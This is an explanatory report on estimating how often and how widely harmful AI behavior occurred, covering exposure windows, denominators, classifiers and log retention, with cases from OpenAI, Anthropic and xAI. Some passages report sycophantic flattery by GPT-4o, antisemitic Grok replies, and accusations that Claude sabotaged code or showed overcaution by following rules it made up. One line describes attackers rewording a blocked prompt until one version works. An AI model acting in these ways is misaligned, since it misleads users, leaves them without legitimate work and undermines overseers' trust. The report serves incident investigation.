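# Estimating how often and how widely a harmful AI model behavior occurred

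## What is counted: exposure, occurrence and harm

Sizing an AI incident means estimating how many times a deployed AI model behaved harmfully, how many people the behavior reached, and how much damage followed. The developer usually makes the first estimate because it holds the records. Regulators, outside researchers and journalists then check that estimate or try to produce their own. The incident typically involves a chat assistant built on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes replies to users' messages.

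Software companies already have a routine for estimating the size of failures. After an outage, site reliability engineers, who keep the service running, write a postmortem, an account of what broke, why, and what effects it had. Google's *Example Postmortem*, about a fictional crash of a Shakespeare search engine, has a one-line impact section that records an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue from a 66-minute outage. A footnote defines impact as the effect on users, revenue and so on. Google's companion chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, criticizes a badly written postmortem for giving no number except the problem's duration, and advises engineers without concrete data to give a well-informed estimate anyway.

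The lost queries in that example are easy to count because a web server returns an error code, HTTP 500, when it cannot complete a request. Monitoring software detected a surge of these errors, and at the peak nearly every request failed. Anyone who used the service in those minutes was affected, so multiplying the rate of traffic by the length of the failure gives a decent first estimate.

A harmful reply comes with no such code. The service stays up, and the server reports success whether the message is a soup recipe or tells someone to stop their heart medication. Most replies from the faulty version are also normal. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before launch had generally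 looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's account read like a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The account includes a timeline, causes and planned fixes, but no equivalent of the 1.21 billion queries. OpenAI describes the kinds of harm that worried it and gives no count of sycophantic replies or of people harmed by them.

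### Three quantities

Exposure means being served by the faulty version of a model or product, whether or not it misbehaved. An occurrence is one instance in which the harmful behavior appeared in an output or an action. Harm is damage to a person or system that followed from an occurrence.

Exposure and occurrence were nearly equal in the Shakespeare outage, but in a behavioral incident they can differ by orders of magnitude, and so can occurrence and harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that shows both differences. For about a week, a misconfiguration on some servers running Claude, the company's assistant, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Many requests went through those servers, but only a small subset of users might have seen a stray Thai greeting. Such a greeting is obviously an error, but it delays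 the reader by only a few seconds. With medical advice, there may be no difference between occurrence and harm, because a single reply can kill someone.

A chain of factors links the quantities:

people harmed = exposed conversations × occurrences per exposed conversation × people reached per occurrence × share of those people harmed

Company records can show exposure and, with work, the rate of occurrence. They rarely show the share of people harmed, because they don't cover what people do after closing the chat. The average number of people reached per occurrence can be below one, if the same user gets the same bad advice three times, or well above one, if someone posts the advice in a family group.

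The number of occurrences depends on written criteria, so an investigator who tightens or loosens them halfway through will change the count even if the behavior is as common as before. People applying the criteria also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable.

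The most widely shared vocabulary for harm comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that drafts policy standards. *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have led to harm is an "AI hazard". Under these definitions, one reply that contributed to a death is an incident, and a faulty update that caused no damage is a hazard even if the behavior occurred a million times. The OECD also distinguishes dimensions of harm that a count of people affected doesn't capture, including severity, geographic scale and reversibility, and acknowledges that psychological and reputational harm are harder to quantify than money lost or people affected.

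### Units and denominators

Before counting occurrences, an investigator has to choose what one of them is an occurrence in. The usual units are these:

- A message is a single prompt or a single reply.
- A conversation is the whole exchange, from the opening prompt to the last reply.
- A user is in practice an account, which may stand for half a person or a household.
- A view is one display of an output to one person, and it matters once an output leaves the chat and circulates.
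- An agent run is one task that a model carries out through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending email. A run may contain hundreds of actions, of which one does the damage.

The choice of unit affects what a count can detect. OpenAI noted that signals of risk for self-harm and harm to others can be "spread across messages" or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A reviewer who reads messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any message in a conversation that is alarming as a whole.

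It also changes the size of the answer, sometimes enormously. Another of Anthropic's bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the replies. The company published five figures for this one bug, covering its own service, its coding tool Claude Code, and two cloud platforms that resell Claude:

| Share misrouted | Of what |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4 requests, when the bug began on August 5 |
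| 16% | Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| About 30% | Claude Code users active in the period, counting anyone with at least one misrouted message |
| 0.18% | Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak |
| Under 0.0004% | Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 |

A headline could quote any row accurately. The figure for users is high partly because a user who sends many requests has many chances to hit the bug. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent about 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouting, since 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one misrouted request, the follow-ups tended to go to the same wrong server. This concentrated the bad replies on fewer users than chance would have, and those users had a worse experience than any of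 the percentages suggests. All five figures count routing, which is exposure, and Anthropic gives no separate count of replies that came out worse.

OpenAI's mental health figures show the same effect. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user share divided by the message share equals the average number of messages per user divided by the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. This ratio is about seven, so flagged users had, on average, about one flagged message for every seven messages that an average user sent. Because the published percentages are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from four to fifteen. For suicidal thinking, OpenAI gave 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but that ratio is harder to interpret because the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent,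 while the message figure also includes implicit ones. All these percentages measure signs shown by users and do not count bad replies from the model.

A denominator can also come from a test instead of real traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated grading found that the earlier GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's desired behavior 27% of the time, and the updated model 92%. OpenAI picked the test cases because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the old model's failure rate of nearly three quarters is not an estimate of how often it mishandled such conversations in daily use.

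### The vocabulary of measurement

A conversation log is the developer's stored record of prompts and replies. A classifier is a program, now often a language model given written criteria, that labels whether a conversation or output shows the behavior. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true occurrences that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are true occurrences. Prevalence is the number of occurrences divided by a stated total, such as messages, conversations, users or views. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with a sample, allowing for chance in which items were drawn. For example, if reviewers find 10 bad conversations in a random sample of 1,000, the estimate is 1% and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

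An accurate classifier can still have low precision when the behavior is rare, meaning that most of the conversations it flags are harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain the behavior, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 99 of the 100, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999 of them. Its precision would be just under 1%, and reporting every flag as an occurrence would overstate the count about a hundredfold. Formulas can correct for this, but they require good estimates of the classifier's error rates.

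### An invented incident

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and an update makes it start encouraging some users to stop taking prescribed medicines. The update goes out gradually, as updates usually do, and engineers withdraw it during the fourth day.

| Day | Average share of traffic on the faulty update | Exposed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 100% | 10 million |
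| 3 | 100% | 10 million |
| 4 | 50% | 5 million |
| Total | 65% | 26 million |

The investigator in this invented case has five quantities to fill in.

1. *Exposed conversations.* The rollout schedule gives 26 million, out of 40 million over the four days. The number of exposed people is smaller, since many people use an assistant more than once in four days.
2. *Occurrences.* These are the exposed conversations in which the assistant encouraged someone to stop a prescribed medicine. The schedule gives no hint of how many there were.
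3. *Occurrences caused by the fault.* The previous version may have given the same bad advice now and then. The fault accounts only for the excess over what that version would have produced on the same traffic.
4. *People affected.* Several occurrences may belong to one anxious user, and a user may be asking on behalf of a parent.
5. *People harmed.* Someone who ignored the advice, or rang a pharmacist first, was affected but unharmed. Someone who stopped a blood thinner and had a stroke was harmed, though an investigator would still have to establish that the advice played a part.

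Only the exposure figure is available on the first afternoon, and it is also the largest, so people tend to repeat it. The other figures can look very different depending on the denominator. Suppose there were 2,600 occurrences, a placeholder that no one has measured. That would be 0.01% of exposed conversations and 0.0065% of all conversations in the four days. If 260,000 of the exposed conversations concerned prescription medicines, 2,600 would also be 1% of that group. For a patient deciding whether to worry about what the assistant told them, the 1% is by far the most informative.

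### Who needs which number

Engineers mostly need to know how many occurrences the fault caused, by version and by hour. Without these counts, they cannot tell whether the rollback worked or whether the next update has the same defect. Google's chapter makes the general point that a team cannot know it has fixed a problem if it cannot measure the problem.

Regulators start from harm and want reports quickly. In the European Union, draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, while developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report under a separate article of the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out many of the details for those developers. Its signatories commit to reporting the start and end dates, the resulting harm, the victims or affected group and the chain of events. They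 also commit to providing a root-cause analysis that describes the model outputs involved, and any related patterns in their monitoring, such as data on near misses. An initial report is due within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. Few investigations will have a sound count by then. Signatories may record what they do not yet know, but they must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

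For high-risk systems, the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for the class of harm and the "Estimated number of users affected", but it does not define "affected". In the invented incident, a company could defensibly count everyone who used the assistant during the rollout, only the people who received the advice, or only those who fell ill. There is still time to settle the definition, because the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

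People who used the invented assistant need to know whether they received the advice and what to do if they followed it. To tell them, the company has to identify the individual conversations and contact the people who had them. A rate is of little use for this, because even a precise estimate from a random sample doesn't show which users received the advice.

The public needs a count, its denominator and a plain statement of what was counted. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the April 2025 update, mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure is the size of the audience and doesn't measure how many of them got a sycophantic reply. Readers who have no other figure may well take it for the size of the incident.

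## Finding when the faulty version was live and who received it

A company can usually work out exposure without reading conversations. It needs a list of what changed, when each change started and stopped, and how much traffic each version served during that time. The list is easy to get wrong because people look for a new model, when the cause is often another kind of change.

### Listing what changed

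A reply depends on much more than a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The investigator should list every change from a few weeks before the first complaint until the behavior stopped, in each of these places:

- the weights themselves, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation
- routing, which determines which servers handle a request
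- sampling code, which picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes
- tools, such as web search
- memory and context management, which control how much of the earlier conversation the model receives
- safety filters, which block, divert or alter requests
- default settings and client software, such as a coding tool that runs on the user's own machine

The list should also include deletions. In December 2024 Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect replies. The exposure window for that bug starts when the workaround was removed, even though the defective code was already there.

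A safety filter can create an exposure window even when it works as intended. For the first two days after launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran hidden safeguards on requests related to building frontier language models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) lists the methods as modified prompts, steering vectors (which push the model's internal state in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning. Users saw no warning and their requests stayed with the same model, so those affected had no way to tell. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026).

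### Start times, stop times and the sum

Start and stop times should come from deployment records, which show which build went to which servers and when. Complaints are a poor substitute. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not tell the first reports of bad replies from ordinary variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only late that month, about three weeks after the first bug went live.

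A record that says "Fixed on September 4" may mean that the first servers received the fix that day, or that the last ones did. Anthropic began deploying its fix for misrouted requests on September 4 and completed the rollout by September 16 on its own service and Google's Vertex AI, and by September 18 on Amazon Bedrock.

Time zones cause smaller errors. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI traced this to a change made at about 3:15 AM PST on May 14. California was on daylight time that day, so the change came at about 10:15 UTC if "PST" meant local time, or 11:15 UTC if it was meant literally. The behavior lasted only a few hours, so a one-hour error is a sizable part of that time.

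With the times settled, the investigator multiplies the traffic in each hour by the share of it that the faulty version served, and adds up the results:

exposed conversations = Σ (conversations in the hour × share on the faulty version in that hour)

In the invented medication incident, the sum is 1 + 20 + 5 = 26 million. Someone who knew only that the update was live on four dates and assumed four full days would get 40 million, which is 54% too high.

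Daily averages work here only because the hypothetical 50% for day 4 is a share of the day's traffic, not of its hours. If engineers had withdrawn the update everywhere at noon, when only 35% of the day's conversations had started, day 4 would contribute 3.5 million conversations rather than 5 million.

### Why the share of users differs from the share of requests

Suppose the system randomly sends 10% of requests to the faulty version. A user who sends *n* requests then has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of reaching it at least once, which is 88% for 20 requests. If the system instead assigns each user to a version once and keeps them there, the chance is 10%, however many requests they send.

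Random routing and fixed assignment expose the same number of requests to the faulty version, but they affect different numbers of people. If 1,000 users send 20 requests each and the faulty version gets 10% of traffic, it serves about 2,000 requests. Random routing spreads these over about 880 people, who get a little over two each, while fixed assignment gives 100 people 20 each. Which is worse depends on the behavior. Advice to stop a heart medication can cause harm in one reply, so random routing puts more people at risk. Flattery that influences someone gradually is probably worse under fixed assignment.

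The 88% figure also holds only if everyone sends 20 requests, but usage varies a lot. If half of users send one request and half send 39, the average is still 20, but only about 54% of users reach the faulty version. Using the average in the formula overstates the number of exposed users whenever usage is uneven. Counting the distinct accounts in the logs that reached the faulty version avoids this problem.

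In the invented incident, the method of assignment matters only on days 1 and 4, because everyone who used the assistant on days 2 and 3 got the faulty version.

### Three bugs at once: Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem covers three bugs that overlapped in time but affected different models and platforms. In the table, the Claude API is the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Anthropic's own servers.

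| Bug | Models | Where | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers configured for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Vertex AI | August 5 | Fix deployed September 4, rollout complete September 16–18 |
| Stray foreign characters and syntax errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | Claude API | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

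Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the misrouting bug. That share rose from 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on August 29 to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. Complaints spiked the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. The rates on Bedrock and Vertex AI stayed far lower, so a single global percentage would have overstated the problem for customers on both.

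These figures don't give a total, even if we assume that traffic was level and that the share stayed at 0.8% until August 28. If the share had remained there until a complete fix on September 4, the misrouted requests would add up to about a quarter of one day's Sonnet 4 traffic. If it had instead jumped to 16% and stayed there until September 16, they would add up to more than three days' traffic. Both extremes are certainly wrong, but they differ by a factor of 13, and only the hourly shares could narrow the range.

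Claude's "sticky" routing was somewhere between random and fixed assignment of users. A figure for users "hit at least once" should therefore be accompanied by one for how often they were hit, which Anthropic did not give.

Because the bugs overlapped, adding up the exposed requests for each bug would count some requests two or three times. In the last week of August, for example, a Sonnet 4 user on the Claude API could have run into the misrouting, the stray characters and possibly the word-selection bug. If the bugs affected requests independently, and the shares of requests exposed to each were *a*, *b* and *c*, the share exposed to at least one would be 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). A company with full logs can count these requests directly, without assuming independence.

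The dates and extent of the word-selection bug were the hardest to determine. The postmortem dates the change to August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another, and for Haiku 3.5 that one-day difference is about a tenth of the time the bug was live. The bug also appeared only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together), and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway, so it may not have affected any requests to that model.

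Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company's usual evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls interfere less with measuring exposure than with counting occurrences, since a routing log need not contain anything that a user typed.

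### Three product changes: Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next large round of complaints came from changes to the products built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names Claude Code and two related products, and rules out the API. Each change ran on its own schedule:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
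- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. This hurt coding quality, and the company removed it on April 20.

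To users this looked like one long decline, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes it as six weeks of complaints with wildly different symptoms. The first two windows overlap from March 26 to April 7, and between April 10 and April 16 none of the three was officially live. A complaint from April 13 therefore needs another explanation. It could be one of the ordinary complaints that arrive at any time, or it could come from someone running an old version, because the April 10 fix came in Claude Code version 2.1.101 and helped only the people who had installed it.

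Unlike in 2025, Anthropic did not report what share of requests or users any of the three changes affected. It did say that most users kept the medium default, which implies that more than half of Claude Code's users worked with the lower setting. For the idle-session bug, its only indication of scope was the phrase "corner case (stale sessions)". For the system prompt, it reported a 3% drop on one evaluation, which measures how much worse the model got but not how many people used it in those four days.

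The idle-session bug also shows that counting everyone who had a faulty build can overestimate how many people were affected. The bug could occur only when a user of that build returned to a session after more than an hour away, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. To find the people it could have reached, an investigator would need session times and display settings as well as version numbers.

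That display change also helped hide the bug from Anthropic's engineers when they tested public builds. Some staff were using a different, internal build, so the company's own experience was a poor guide to what customers were getting. The complaints were a better guide because, as Willison (2026) remarked, they had real causes in the software around the models.

### A window set by a prompt: Grok in July 2025

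On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI's explanation, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reposts in full, gives unusually precise times for when the faulty version was live. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot began appending an outdated set of instructions to its prompt. xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8, a little over 16 hours later.

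xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using its models was affected, so a list of model releases would not have shown the fault. xAI looked for the cause with ablations, tests that remove one piece at a time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed three lines, including an instruction to reflect the tone of the post the bot was answering. If the update reached all traffic at once, the number of exposed replies is the number that Grok posted on X in those 16 hours. xAI did not publish that number or the share of traffic that received the update.

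The start time is open to dispute. News outlets were already reporting antisemitic replies on Sunday, July 6. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes one about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which followed an update Musk had promoted on Friday. eWeek reports that in June Grok still called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, so something had changed before Monday night.

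Several versions of Grok's system prompt could be the faulty one. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI edited the public prompt over the holiday weekend to encourage "politically incorrect" claims. eWeek counts several more prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday. In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, the programmer Lucas Hansen dated a prompt change to Monday and pointed out that such edits can alter behavior without a full update. The New York Times tested Grok across these prompt versions and found that its political answers had moved right by July 11 on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's summary, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

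xAI's 16 hours may still be right for the worst replies, if the weekend's edits produced only the milder ones. But code that went live on Monday night can't explain a reply from Sunday. An investigator counting all antisemitic replies would have to start earlier, and starting from Friday's update would make the window roughly six times as long.

The end of the window is more certain, but it marks only when new replies stopped. Nearly three hours after the shutdown, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was still working to remove the old replies, which people could read until they were taken down.

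The symptom then came back with a different cause. xAI's next model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" on July 8. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this. An investigator who searched all of July's replies for that word would mix two faults that had different causes and were live at different times.

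### Gaps in the records

Ideally, every stored reply carries labels for the model, the prompt version, the client build and the group of servers that produced it. If the labels are missing, the rollout schedule still gives the probability that each conversation was exposed to the faulty version. In the invented incident, that probability is 10% on day 1, 100% on days 2 and 3, and an average of 50% on day 4. The missing labels make no difference on days 2 and 3, and the company can still get the total of 26 million by adding up the probabilities. But it can't tell which 6 million of the 20 million conversations on days 1 and 4 were exposed, so it must either warn everyone from those two days or leave out some people who got the faulty version.

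Users' records sometimes supply the missing information. In November 2026 several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus asked one of them for session IDs. Freedom Bunker reports that another of the developers, the matchmaking company Keeper, had a production code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author.

Questioning the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out when a faulty version was live. Drew Breunig, a company founder cited in РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, notes that a model will almost always apologize after a failed session, even if its decision was correct. Czopek reports that during the July incident a post from Grok blamed "an earlier model iteration", but xAI's investigation later found that the model was not the cause.

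Outdated documents can mislead people about when a behavior was live. Anthropic ended Fable 5's hidden safeguards on June 10, but the original description was still on its website in November, with no changelog. Freedom Bunker found people sharing it as proof of what Claude was doing that week.

An alias is a model name, often ending in "latest", that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing any code, which hides the change from the customer. In the invented incident, a clinic whose app used an alias would find the same model name in its logs before, during and after the faulty update. The provider can work out when the clinic was using the faulty version only if it has kept a dated record of which version the alias pointed to.

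Users can still receive faulty replies after the rollback if an application has cached them. Some applications store finished answers to common questions and reuse them to save money. If the clinic's app had stored a faulty answer about blood thinners on day 3, it could still show that answer on day 10 without sending the developer a new request. The prompt caching that Anthropic describes in its 2026 postmortem stores the processed input instead, and the model still writes a new reply each time.

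The behavior may be older than the suspected change. Some of the developers who complained in November 2026 suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude to hold back on AI research, and the company had limited some research abilities in Fable 5.2. Arbus attributed part of the behavior to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happened with other models, including Opus 5.5, according to РБК-Україна. If so, the new training can't fully explain the behavior, and counting only Fable 5.2's users would miss many of the people affected. But the claim comes from the accused company, and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon responded by asking for third-party tests.

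A gradual rollout lets the investigator check whether the update caused the behavior. On day 1 of the invented incident, the update handled 1 million conversations and the previous version handled 9 million, with much the same mix of questions. If the assistant told people to stop their medicines at the same rate in both groups, the update isn't the cause, and the investigator has to go back to the list of changes.

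## Finding which records survive

In the invented medication incident, the faulty update handled 26 million conversations, according to deployment records. To find out how many contained the bad advice, someone has to examine the text, but developers delete much of it on a schedule or never store it. The investigator therefore has to stop the deletions before working out how to count the affected conversations.

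### What to freeze on the first day

Whatever will disappear soonest comes first. For the invented incident, the list would be roughly this:

- conversations from the exposure window and from a week or two before it, starting with temporary chats and the oldest logs
- chats that users have deleted but that the company has not yet erased from its storage
- the time, account, product, model version and prompt version of each conversation
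- request counts and bills for customers whose text the company does not keep
- scores that safety classifiers have already assigned
- complaints and thumbs-down ratings, with the conversations attached to them
- the faulty version itself, including its system prompt and sampling code, so that engineers can run it again

The company should also ask cloud resellers and large customers to pause their own deletions, since it cannot do that for them.

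A company may keep text past the promised deletion date only if its terms allow it. OpenAI's *Your data*, which covers the company's API, allows longer retention where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. Dangerous medical advice easily meets that condition. For Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows longer retention for legal compliance and for enforcing the usage policy. Because that policy governs what customers do, it is a weaker basis for keeping text when the model misbehaved and the customer broke no rule. For Anthropic's most capable models, *Covered Models* explicitly allows longer retention for safety investigations.

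### How long developers keep conversations

The consumer terms below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Product | Ordinary term | Main exceptions | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if already de-identified | November 2026 |
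| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | None listed | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept for zero-retention customers | November 2026 |
| Claude, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged | July 2026 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept under a zero-retention agreement; up to 2 years if flagged | June 2026 |
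| Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses | November 2026 |
| Gemini apps, saved chats | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat | October 2026 |
| Gemini apps, temporary chats | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if submitted with feedback and reviewed | October 2026 |

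Under Google's terms, the invented assistant would have started losing its day 1 temporary chats on day 4, about when engineers withdrew the update. A conversation may still exist after its API log expires, however, because some OpenAI features store conversations separately until the customer deletes them.

### Text the developer cannot read

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI still keeps what it calls system data, which includes usage statistics and billing information. It can therefore tell how much traffic a hospital with such a contract sent, but not what any reply contained.

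When customers use a model through a cloud reseller, the text may exist where the developer can't access it. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator, wrote that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, kept prompts and replies for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data stays with Amazon when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, also an Amazon service. An investigator therefore needs to record which Amazon service the customer used.

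These arrangements also change within a model's lifetime. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. It argued that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a blocked prompt hundreds of times until one version works. After many businesses objected, Anthropic announced a system for storing the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. Investigators of a Fable 5 fault in July would therefore have had a month of business conversations to examine, but by October they might have had none from customers who took the offer.

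### How missing records bias the count

When a behavior is discovered late, records from the start of the exposure window are the first to be lost. Suppose the invented assistant's logs expire after exactly 30 days, so the text from day 1 disappears on day 31. An investigator who begins on the morning of day 33 has lost days 1 and 2, which held 11 million of the 26 million exposed conversations. By day 35, the text of all the exposed conversations is gone. The investigator who began on day 33 could apply the rate from the surviving days to the lost ones, but the old and new versions ran side by side on similar traffic on day 1, and that comparison is harder to replace.

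Deletion by users causes a different error, because people who delete a chat may have had a different kind of chat. For a rare behavior:

measured rate ≈ true rate × (share of occurrences kept ÷ share of other conversations kept)

Suppose the true rate in the invented incident is 0.125% of exposed conversations, or 32,500 occurrences, which replaces the earlier placeholder of 2,600. If users deleted 30% of the conversations with the bad advice and 10% of the others, an investigator reading the surviving conversations would measure a rate of about 0.097%. Multiplying that by the 26 million exposed conversations gives about 25,300 occurrences, 22% too low. The estimate could instead be too high if people who realized the advice was dangerous kept the chat as evidence.

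Because deleted chats are not erased immediately, a company can run the same classifier on a random sample of those awaiting erasure and compare the rate with that of saved chats. It should use de-identified text and keep only the totals, since people have asked it to delete these conversations.

Retention rules for flagged content also skew which old records survive. Six months after an incident on the Claude API, most of the text still in Anthropic's logs would be conversations that its safety systems had flagged. A rate computed from them would reflect what the classifiers were set to detect at the time and would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

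### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times and other news organizations, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted it to stop destroying ChatGPT's outputs. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*).

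In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with ordinary API traffic. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero retention were exempt. OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for those API customers.

Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI objected on June 3 that nothing in the record justified such a sweeping order and that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order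 To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. That inference concerns only the direction of the bias caused by deletion, and an estimate would also need its size.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended as of September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), issued on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts.

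Lightcap says the remaining data runs from April to September 2025. It probably starts before the order because some deleted chats were still awaiting erasure in May. If so, the data may include deleted conversations from late April, when the sycophantic GPT-4o update was live. Those would be well suited to testing whether users deleted chats from that period unusually often, but OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations, so an incident investigator may not be allowed to open them.

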